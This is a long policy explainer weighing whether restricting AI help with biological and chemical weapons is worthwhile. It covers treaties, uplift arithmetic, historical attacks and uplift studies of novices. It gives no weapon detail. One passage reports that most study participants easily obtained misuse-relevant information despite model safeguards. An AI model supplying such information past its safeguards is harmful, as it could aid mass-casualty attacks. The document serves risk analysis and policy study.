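# Biological and chemical misuse of AI, and whether restrictions are worth having if the technology is coming anyway

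## What is the dispute about?

Biological and chemical misuse of AI means using an AI model to help make or use weapons that work by disease or poison. Governments have worried about this for several years. In 2023 a White House executive order called for tests of whether AI could lower the barriers to such weapons (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models) have since restricted what those models will do in biology and chemistry. A common objection is that if one company withholds a capability, another company or country will release it anyway, so the restriction will have drawbacks without preventing anything. This discussion uses only published material on risk and policy and omits technical detail that could help an attacker.

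### Three claims

People on both sides tend to run three claims together, so it helps to give each a name.

1. The danger claim: an AI model could help someone cause mass harm with a biological or chemical weapon.
2. The spread claim: that capability will become widely available whatever anyone does.
3. The futility claim: restrictions on the capability are therefore useless.

The inevitability argument is the step from the spread claim to the futility claim, and most of the dispute is about this step. It is invalid as it stands. Everyone will die whatever doctors do, but medicine is still useful because it changes when people die and how many of them die young. A defender of the argument has to explain why timing and numbers don't matter for weapons, which takes at least four further premises by my count.

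One disagreement is about time. Restrictions that only delay the spread of the capability are still useful if something worthwhile happens during the delay. An August 2026 report from RAND, an American policy research institute, proposes nine overlapping defences and estimates that the hardest would take more than four years to build. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises the report. Its lead author, Guerra (2026), argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that the defences should be in place before anyone shows that an AI-enabled weapon works. On that view, a two-year delay gives people two more years to build them. Delay would help even if nobody built anything. If attacks came at a steady rate once the capability had spread, a two-year delay would prevent two years' worth of them over any longer fixed period. A critic can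 fairly answer that the same restrictions slow down the scientists working on the defences, but this is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of delay and doesn't show that restrictions are futile.

A second premise concerns how widely the capability will spread. "It will spread" could mean to a handful of governments and some well-equipped laboratories, or to anyone with a laptop. The claim that restrictions are futile depends on something close to the second meaning, because a restriction that keeps the capability from most of the people who would misuse it still does a good deal of good, even if some of them get it.

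The phrase "whatever anyone does" can also refer to one company acting alone or to many acting together. It is plausible that no single company can stop a capability from spreading, but the leading companies and their governments might still be able to slow it together, just as voters together decide an election that no single voter decides. Showing that one firm can't succeed alone is therefore not enough to rule out a law or a treaty.

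The inference also assumes that the AI model is the only place to put an obstacle to misuse. Raj Panjabi disagrees in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026). He writes that even if a model can write a research protocol, carrying it out still takes a capable person with materials, equipment and a laboratory. If he is right, controls on these physical resources could make misuse harder even after the knowledge has spread everywhere.

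None of this refutes the claim that restrictions are futile. Restrictions on AI models would achieve almost nothing if free copies of every capability appeared within weeks and reached everybody, governments never cooperated, and the physical obstacles were falling too. Each of those conditions has to be checked against the evidence. Even if the futility claim is false, restrictions may not be worth having. Most critics don't need to show that restrictions are useless. A restriction that gains six months but shuts thousands of honest biologists out of a valuable tool might do some good and still do more harm than good overall.

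Some people doubt that AI adds to the danger, and they often oppose restrictions too, but for a different reason. If AI adds little to what a good library offers, they argue, there is little to restrict. A critic can argue that the models don't help and, failing that, that nobody can stop the ones that do. But the two arguments don't reinforce each other, because the more harmless the capability is, the less its spread matters.

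### The weapons and the treaties

A biological weapon uses a living agent such as a bacterium or a virus, or a toxin that a living thing produces, to cause illness or death. Some of these agents pass from person to person, so a single release can harm people beyond those it first reaches. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans these weapons. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, the treaty's 189 member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons or help anyone else get them, and to destroy any they hold or convert them to peaceful use. The ban also covers equipment designed to deliver them. It depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine.

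A chemical weapon harms people by poisoning them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use one, and requires them to destroy any existing stocks and the facilities that made them. As with biological weapons, purpose matters more than substance. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, every toxic chemical and every ingredient for one counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. The same industrial chemical can therefore be lawful for one holder to have and a prohibited weapon when held by another. Toxins fall under both the chemical and biological weapons conventions because they are poisons that come from organisms.

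Only the chemical treaty has inspections. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that members make declarations and accept routine verification for listed chemicals, and that any member that doubts another's compliance can demand a surprise inspection "any time, anywhere", which the other has no right to refuse. Under the biological treaty, a suspicious government can consult the other side or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but has few other options. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the biological treaty's members that it provides no way to verify compliance. A working group has spent four years on this and other weaknesses. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat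 Initiative, an American non-profit, the group had five negotiating days left after its August session to finish recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

States have broken both treaties, but both require governments to obey the ban and to enforce it on people within their territory. A lone person who makes such a weapon is therefore already a criminal in any country that has met that requirement. Hardly anyone in the dispute over AI thinks making one should be legal. The disagreement is over whether anyone can usefully hinder such a person beforehand.

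### Which models, which people

The debate involves two kinds of AI. A general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from vast amounts of text and answers questions on almost any subject, including biology. A biological design tool has learned from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or proposes new ones. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, and argue that the methods developers use to make language models behave safely transfer poorly to biological models. The two kinds are less distinct than they used to be, because language models can now operate other programs, including scientific software.

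The other distinction is about who controls a model after its release. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts and change the rules. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), run the model privately and alter it. The developer can't see what people do with the model or take back their copies. Most biological AI tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks. Open-weight models provide much of the support for the spread claim.

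The dispute is also about who might do harm. ScholarPeer describes how RAND's analysts sorted would-be attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose science is close to America's. They found that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker with little training, but a state programme will mostly get what it needs, so other governments have to deter it. RAND considered only events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, so its findings may not apply to smaller attacks. Chan and colleagues add that AI may help states less in relative terms, because states can already do so much, though even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

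*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the aim of keeping weapons capabilities "out of novices' hands". The inevitability argument that a rival government could train an equally capable model may well be right, but it counts against a restriction with this aim only if the rival's model then reaches novices, for example through an open release or theft.

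### Three terms

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. A model's correct answer gives no uplift to someone who could have found it with a few minutes' searching, so a frightening transcript of a chatbot's answers is poor evidence of uplift by itself.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. It differs from uplift, because a large uplift on one task may add little risk. Suppose a plan has two parts that must both succeed, and a person has a one-in-ten chance at each, or one in a hundred overall. A model that raises the chance on one part to one in two raises the overall chance to one in twenty, a fivefold increase. If the person had no chance on the other part, the same uplift would leave the overall chance at zero.

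Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which changes as new models are released. A developer whose new model is slightly more capable than last month's free one can truthfully report that it adds almost no risk. If each later developer does the same, a dozen releases might still add up to a large change. This is a reason to ask what a model was compared with whenever somebody reports that its marginal risk is small.

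Knowledge or tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nearly everything in this field is dual-use, so restrictions also hinder beneficial work, and misuse is hard to recognise. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed five cases in which it had stopped people from using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that two of the cases involved research that enhances dangerous viruses, which scientists also do to understand pandemics, and that Anthropic found it difficult to determine intent. The company did not present the cases as signs of an imminent threat. Panjabi complains that most readers of such a disclosure decide either that AI has made these weapons frighteningly easy to get or that the safeguards worked and all is well.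 In Panjabi's view, readers need to know what the model could and could not have done for the person using it.

### The position in December 2026

Leading developers apply special safeguards to biology, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans, to stop their models from giving dangerous help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says several of them added such measures in 2025 because they "could not rule out" that their systems might help novices, which is weaker than finding that the systems do help. The report describes the size of the added risk as substantially uncertain, and informed people disagree about it. Guerra told a reporter for Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% said that AI already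 meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years.

Nobody has publicly attributed a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack to help from an AI model. Some violent people do turn to chatbots for help, however. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters had used them. According to McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism found that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. I think we can infer rather little from the absence of a biological or chemical case, since such attacks were rare before chatbots existed.

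Some leaders of AI companies want governments to constrain the technology. On 23 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Amodei called on states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to work out how to verify what models can do (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure. Two weeks later President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord for the companies to strengthen their internal controls on risks including biosecurity. Panjabi objects that it largely lets the companies decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

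## Why might AI let one person do what once took a team?

Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, few have the skill to do it with a disease, and hardly anyone today has both the wish and the skill. If AI supplies the skill, some people who now have only the wish will have both. This single-actor argument explains why so much of the debate is about individuals, even though states have run far larger weapons programmes.

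Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, adds that people with the ability to kill on a large scale may be less likely than average to have the motive. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but usually lacks the discipline to learn how. Amodei fears that a capable model would give the loner a virologist's skill without a virologist's reasons to hold back. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would empower "extreme individuals".

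Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against the negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei replies that people who succeed at a hard attack must be capable, however rare the motive is among capable people in general. This works for difficult attacks, but less well for shootings and simple bombings, which need little skill. If educated people are common among those attackers too, the correlation may be weaker than Amodei thinks.

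### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common household materials. In fact a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom regards this as luck. Nobody knew before the physics was done that bombs would be hard to make, and the next discovery might be easier to turn into a weapon.

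Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half lasting over a decade. Three features of the present world create the danger: states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and human motives vary widely. A few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, and Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

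The argument that a few people willing to cause mass destruction make disaster nearly certain relies on large numbers. For almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. If enough people are able to do it, somebody will. But Bostrom doesn't think every dangerous technology would lead to disaster this way, because a less destructive technology would have to be easier to use to pose the same threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could in a year make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

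Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The case for restricting AI models in biology requires only a much weaker claim, because an attack that killed a hundred thousand people would be well worth preventing even though it would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

### The arithmetic

The core of the argument is a multiplication:

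expected attempts a year = people able to make an attempt × share of them willing to make one that year

Suppose that 30,000 people in the world are able to carry out an attack and that one in a million of them is willing to try in any given year. (All the numbers in this part are invented.) The expected number of attempts is 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years. If AI raises the number of able people to 3 million without making anyone more willing, the expected number rises to 3 a year, and the chance of at least one attempt in a given year rises from about 3% to about 95%. The share of willing people is still far too small for a survey to detect.

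The formula treats ability as something a person either has or lacks, but some people would nearly always fail, some would have a fair chance, and most attempts would come to nothing. If one in ten attempts by the original 30,000 succeeds, and one in a thousand by the newcomers, the trained people produce 0.003 successful attacks a year. The newcomers, who make about a hundred times as many attempts, produce roughly another 0.003. A hundredfold rise in attempts therefore only doubles the number of successes. A doubling is still bad if each success is a catastrophe, but it is a very different forecast from three disasters a year. The extra failures would also give the police more chances to notice something, and would hurt some people.

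The formula also uses the share of able people who are willing, which may differ greatly from the share in the whole population. If Amodei is right about the negative correlation, the willing share might be one in ten million among trained people and one in a million among everybody else. The starting rate is then only 0.003 attempts a year, and adding about 3 million ordinary people raises it a thousandfold. If willing newcomers tend to be impatient or disorganised, the increase is smaller. The size of the increase depends on how the people AI newly enables differ from those who were already able, and nobody has measured that.

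### Two American attacks

There are few past cases to learn from. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, of which only one killed anyone. Many of the incidents were hoaxes or threats. Two of the real attacks combined ability and motive in different ways.

In September 1984, followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh, who had founded a commune in Oregon, gave at least 751 people salmonellosis in the town of The Dalles. The attack was a rehearsal for a plan to influence a county election by keeping other voters at home, according to CHDS's *Rajneeshee Bioterror Attack*, a summary from an American school of homeland security. Nobody died. The county normally recorded fewer than five cases a year, yet health officials thought a deliberate cause unlikely. *Large Community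 Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* (Torok, Tauxe and colleagues, 1997) reports that more than a year passed before investigators had enough evidence to link the commune to the outbreak, and that the essential evidence came from separate criminal investigations.

These attackers were an organised group with a limited political aim, not disturbed loners. They wanted to make people ill for a day or two, so a more capable weapon would have been little use to them. The share of people willing to use *some* biological weapon is therefore a poor estimate of the share willing to use one that kills thousands, and anyone who puts a number into the formula has to say which kind of attack it refers to.

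The anthrax letters of 2001, sent to journalists and politicians, killed five people and sickened 17. In 2010 the US Justice Department closed its investigation, concluding that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, had acted alone. No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins had killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. He had denied involvement, and the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that his family and some friends still insisted he was innocent. Officials suspected that his mental health was failing and that he wanted to show the importance of an anthrax vaccine he worked on, but The Washington Times (2008) noted that nobody will ever know the motive for certain.

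If the official account is right, one person was enough, and he was the kind of person whom Amodei describes as unlikely to do it. That doesn't refute Amodei, who discusses the case and claims only that such people are rare. Scientists who met in Switzerland to discuss misuse similarly noted that the tools had been available for years and that the letters were the only large-scale misuse of research so far (*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, 2018). But the case shows that a career, a security-conscious employer and years of training don't always stop someone capable of an attack from wanting to carry one out. A federal judge later authorised a study of Ivins's mental health and its lessons for preventing attacks, which became the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). Checks on staff might have stopped an attack like this one, but restrictions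 on a chatbot would have done nothing, since the attacker already had the expertise.

Both attacks killed far fewer people than would die in the scenarios that worry Amodei and Bostrom. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn against taking much comfort from this. In past studies of chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that killed ten times as many people were only about three times rarer. If that pattern holds, attacks ten times as deadly account for about three times as many expected deaths, and most of the expected harm comes from attacks larger than any yet seen. The pattern may well not hold for attacks that kill millions, since it is based on attacks that killed a handful of people, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their estimates as highly uncertain.

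### How many people would be willing?

Attacks may have been rare because few people could carry them out or because few wanted to. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the cause was mostly a lack of means, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The past record can't show which explanation is right, because it reflects only the product of ability and motive. Each row of the table below uses invented numbers that give the same 0.03 attempts a year today.

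| People able today | Share willing each year | Attempts a year today | Attempts a year if 3 million are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 300 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.03 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Two people who agree about the history of biological and chemical attacks can still make forecasts that differ by a factor of a thousand. The fewer people who have been able to carry out such attacks until now, the less we can infer from the rarity of attacks about what would happen if millions could.

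Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that violent people may not actually do what a model makes possible, and he says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It could also take months, and most disturbed people don't have that much patience. If only one in a hundred willing newcomers kept going, the newcomers would make 0.03 attempts a year, and the total would double instead of rising a hundredfold.

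Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Some ideological terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and however rare a motive is, someone needs to act on it only once. The kinds of violence people commit also change. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later replaced it without any new technology, apparently because killers copied one another. Bostrom likewise expects the first use of an easy weapon to make others more likely to think of using one. If both are right, the share of people willing to attack can change, and attacks would be more likely to come in a cluster after years of calm than at a steady rate. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

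Since the formula multiplies two factors, halving the share of people who are willing would do as much good as halving the number who are able. In a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes reducing the willing share by deradicalising people. Bostrom thinks changing motives has only limited promise. Deradicalisation would help against movements that recruit and publish, but a person with a private grievance and no known associates is very hard to find in time.

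### Is skill the real barrier?

The arithmetic assumes that AI can make millions more people able to build a weapon, which most sceptics dispute. Their main objection is that building one takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In early 2024 the newsletter Hyperdimensional compared this to cooking, where ChatGPT might explain how to make an elaborate French hare dish but the reader still couldn't make it. A weapon also takes specialised equipment and a lot of experimentation, and the newsletter argued that anyone who already has all of this hardly needs AI.

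The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* uses history to support the same view. Living organisms change and behave unpredictably, so people learn to work with them through long trial and error, and the article considers this skill a greater barrier than getting materials. If bioweapons were easy to develop, it argues, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded, yet even well-funded groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have struggled. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), a review of research on synthetic biology, found that studies of real would-be bioterrorists consistently stress the difficulties they faced.

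Some earlier warnings about new technology replacing skill were false alarms. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) discusses predictions that kits and amateur laboratories would soon let almost anybody engineer organisms at home, and treats the resulting fear of terrorism as one of several "myths". Anyone who predicts that AI will remove the need for skill should explain why AI differs from those earlier technologies.

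Amodei's explanation is that a model, unlike a textbook or a kit, can help when something goes wrong. It can answer questions over weeks or months, much as technical support guides a customer who doesn't understand computers. Some of what people call tacit knowledge may only be knowledge that nobody has written down, and a patient tutor could convey a good part of that. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, arguing that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

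The disagreement is partly about what skill consists of. Better models will reduce the need for it if it is mostly unwritten facts and judgement about what to try next, but they will do so much more slowly if it lies in trained hands and eyes, because the user still has to practise. Most practical skills involve both. We can't work out the proportions from historical cases, because nobody in them had a capable model to consult. We can only measure them with tests that compare people working with and without AI.

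A sceptic could accept that AI can supply the skill and still hold, as Panjabi does, that physical obstacles stand in the way, such as obtaining materials and equipment. Amodei thinks advances in biology have already lowered these obstacles, especially by making materials easier to get. The two sides differ less here than they seem to, because both want controls on made-to-order DNA. Hyperdimensional favours these and controls on equipment in place of controls on AI models, while Amodei wants DNA orders screened and safeguards on models as well.

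A team brings together several specialisms, divides the labour, raises money and keeps its members going when things fail. AI might supply much of the specialist advice and perhaps some of the planning, but it does less for the manual work. A team is also a weakness for anyone planning a crime. If one person in a million is willing, a plotter who needs four accomplices will struggle to find them, and every approach to a possible recruit risks a call to the police. Groups such as the Oregon commune avoided this problem by gathering committed people first. A lone attacker with an AI assistant wouldn't have to recruit anybody, so fewer people would be in a position to back out or inform. That would matter even if the attacker learned nothing from the AI that a good colleague couldn't have taught.

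### Novices or trained people?

A person with a science degree might have most of what an attack requires and lack one or two things. Hyperdimensional argues that people with the skill don't need AI and people without it can't use it, but this leaves out everyone in between. Several writers on biosecurity therefore think that partly or fully trained people should be the first concern, ahead of complete novices.

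Sandberg and Nelson support a version of this view with a simple model in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). An actor has to get through a series of steps, and the chance of passing each one rises with the actor's "power", which includes resources in general, not only training. Weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones, but the model implies that an attack would probably come from a strong actor, because a weak one has to be lucky many times in a row. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

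An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 1,000 strong actors pass each step nine times in ten, a million weak ones pass three times in ten, and all are equally willing. With ten steps, about 349 strong actors and six weak ones would succeed. With five steps, about 590 strong actors and 2,430 weak ones would. Halving the number of steps raises the weak actors' share of the successes from under 2% to about 80%.

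Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an actor most, so help with easy steps would change little. This partly supports the sceptics, since one physical obstacle could hold back most novices even if a model removed several others. It also means that the danger could rise suddenly if that obstacle were removed.

A model will probably be useful to trained people well before it can guide a beginner through the whole process, because trained people know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and can fill the gaps themselves. If developers wait for novices to succeed in tests before they tighten safeguards, the model may already have been helping more knowledgeable people for some time. The counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts, so if the same share of each group is willing to cause harm, nearly all the willing people are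 novices. The two arguments are compatible, because trained people could be the larger risk in the next few years and novices the larger one later, if models improve enough to remove most of the steps.

Restricting detailed help for people with no background in biology hinders science very little. Restricting it for trained people is much harder, because nearly everything they ask about has both legitimate and harmful uses.

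## How much do AI models help in tests?

Researchers have three main ways to measure how much AI models help with biology. In question benchmarks, researchers give a model an exam, with no human user. In written-planning studies, people write a plan with or without a model's help, and experts grade it. In laboratory trials, people do practical work with or without a model's help, and assessors check whether the work succeeded.

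Only laboratory trials test whether a model can supply practical skill, but they are slow and expensive, and the models are usually out of date by the time the results appear. A benchmark takes hours and can cover every new model, but it measures only what the model can answer, not whether a person could use the answers. In a written-plan test, a person has to ask the model for the right help and organize it, but nobody carries out the plan, so the grade is an expert's guess about what would happen.

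### Exams for models

Models do very well on exams. One of the best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in working with viruses. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on this test in 2025, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

SecureBio, an American non-profit, combines several biology benchmarks into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index. The benchmarks range from solving laboratory problems to writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise in the index from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because their developers have trained them to refuse risky questions, which can lower the score. A lower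 score may therefore reflect only better safeguards, and anyone who could remove them would still have the more capable model.

Scores are lower on routine laboratory work. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had adapted a published procedure to a new experiment, and asked nine models to make the same kind of change. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the marks, and the other eight earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even the best of ten attempts fell well short of full marks. An answer can earn most of its marks and still contain a mistake that ruins the experiment, so a score of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the experiments would work.

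### Novices with a model at a computer

Researchers can turn a benchmark into a test of uplift by giving its questions to people, some with a model and some without. Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, did this with eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computing task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

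Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Four of the task sets also had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with models outscored the experts on three.

The fourfold ratio may make the gain sound larger than it is. Several of the benchmarks ask people to pick out every true statement from a list of between four and ten, so someone who guesses has at best a one-in-sixteen chance of being right. When scores start that low, a moderate gain produces a large ratio. In an invented example, a rise from 5% to 20% is fourfold and a rise from 60% to 75% is only 1.25-fold, though both are 15 percentage points. The comparison is also a little unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as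 having ample time. Six of the eight task sets depended on the same ten people, which is a small group to generalise from. Some of the participants had experience testing or prompting language models.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so the novices must have failed to ask for the best answer or to recognise it when they got it. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use the models better, even if the models don't improve. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards at the time.

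### Written plans

The first well-known planning studies date from 2024. RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without AI models from the summer of 2023 (recounted in Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of them GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

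Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger study on one of the company's models before its release. The 527 participants had a little scientific education. The study covered four kinds of weapon, and about 140 people were in the biological part. Some planned with the internet alone, and some used the model from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model one day and revised it with the model the next, so the researchers could measure how much the model helped people improve a plan separately from how much it helped them write one. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

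The researchers found no "material" uplift in biology. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. A model that helped a good deal with first drafts but not with revision would not meet this definition, so the finding does not show that the model gave no help. The model gave material uplift for only one of the four kinds of weapon. Amazon then added safeguards, and the researchers report that the model no longer gave material uplift when they tested it again.

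Experts also judged the model's teaching to be at least as good as an expert's in 19% of the biology cases, but the users' plans still didn't get materially better. Good advice evidently isn't enough to produce a good plan, because the user also has to understand it, connect it to the rest of the plan and notice what is missing.

### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological subjects. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models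 ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the filters did not affect the results.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All five tasks used low-risk materials, and three of them, the core tasks, served as a simplified stand-in for the work of producing a virus. Participants could attempt each task as many times as they liked. Assessors decided whether each sample was good enough without knowing which group it came from.

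Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the main measure. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the model group would still occur by chance about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gave no evidence on its main measure that models help.

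The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, by 3 to 14 percentage points, and was 2 points behind on the fifth. The largest gap, 68.8% against 55.3%, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). That gap was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but attendance could have depended on how well the work was going, so the comparison of everyone who started is more trustworthy.

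### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

How much a null result tells us depends on how small an effect the test could have detected. A bathroom scale, for example, reads the same whether or not the person on it is holding a letter, even though the letter has weight.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. Only nine people finished, so few that one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. The researchers later calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

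The completion rate for novices with models was 0.79 times the rate for those without (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with models cutting novices' success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. It makes a fourfold improvement unlikely, which matters because many people had expected a large effect.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that AI help multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. But other versions of the model gave similar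 combined figures, which makes it less likely that the estimate comes from a convenient choice of method.

The model group also got further on tasks it didn't finish. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached the stage. Partial progress doesn't produce a weapon, but participants had only eight weeks, and people who have passed the early obstacles may succeed with more time.

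If the same number of novices tried, a factor of 1.4 would raise successes by 40%, which is small compared with the hundredfold increase in able people in the earlier hypothetical example about lone attackers. But people with models also started more of the tasks. Everyone in the trial received an hourly wage for turning up. Outside the trial, a model might matter more by persuading people that a project is possible than by making them better at it.

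### What the novices did with the models

Participants with models sent them an average of 23 messages a day, but both they and the group without models named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a task may teach manual technique better than reading about it. The heaviest users of the models were no more successful than the lightest on the one task that enough people completed to allow a comparison.

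For one task, models often gave wrong technical details. People with models asked for their materials sooner than people without them, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Between the second week and the eighth, people using models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. This is a good reason to be careful with people's estimates of what they could have done without AI.

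The trial also poses a problem for sceptics who regard tacit knowledge as the main barrier. The researchers had expected novices to struggle with one core task, which relies on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. At least some of this practical skill is easier to acquire alone than experts had assumed, with or without AI. More than four-fifths of the participants in both groups failed the other two core tasks.

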